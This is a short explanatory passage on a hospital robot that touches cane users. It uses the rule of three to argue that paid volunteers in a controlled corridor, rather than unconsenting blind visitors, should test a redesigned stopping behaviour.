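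A warning on the wall is a poor long-term answer to a robot that touches cane users. The hospital should first change how the robot moves, for example by making it stop whenever anyone comes within two metres and stay still until they have passed, and then test whether the change worked. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 3,000 passes without a touch to show that the robot now touches fewer than one cane user in 1,000. At 100 passes a month, that would mean experimenting for two and a half years on blind visitors who never agreed to it. Ten paid volunteers who use canes could make 3,000 passes in a few days, in an empty corridor, with someone ready to stop the robot.
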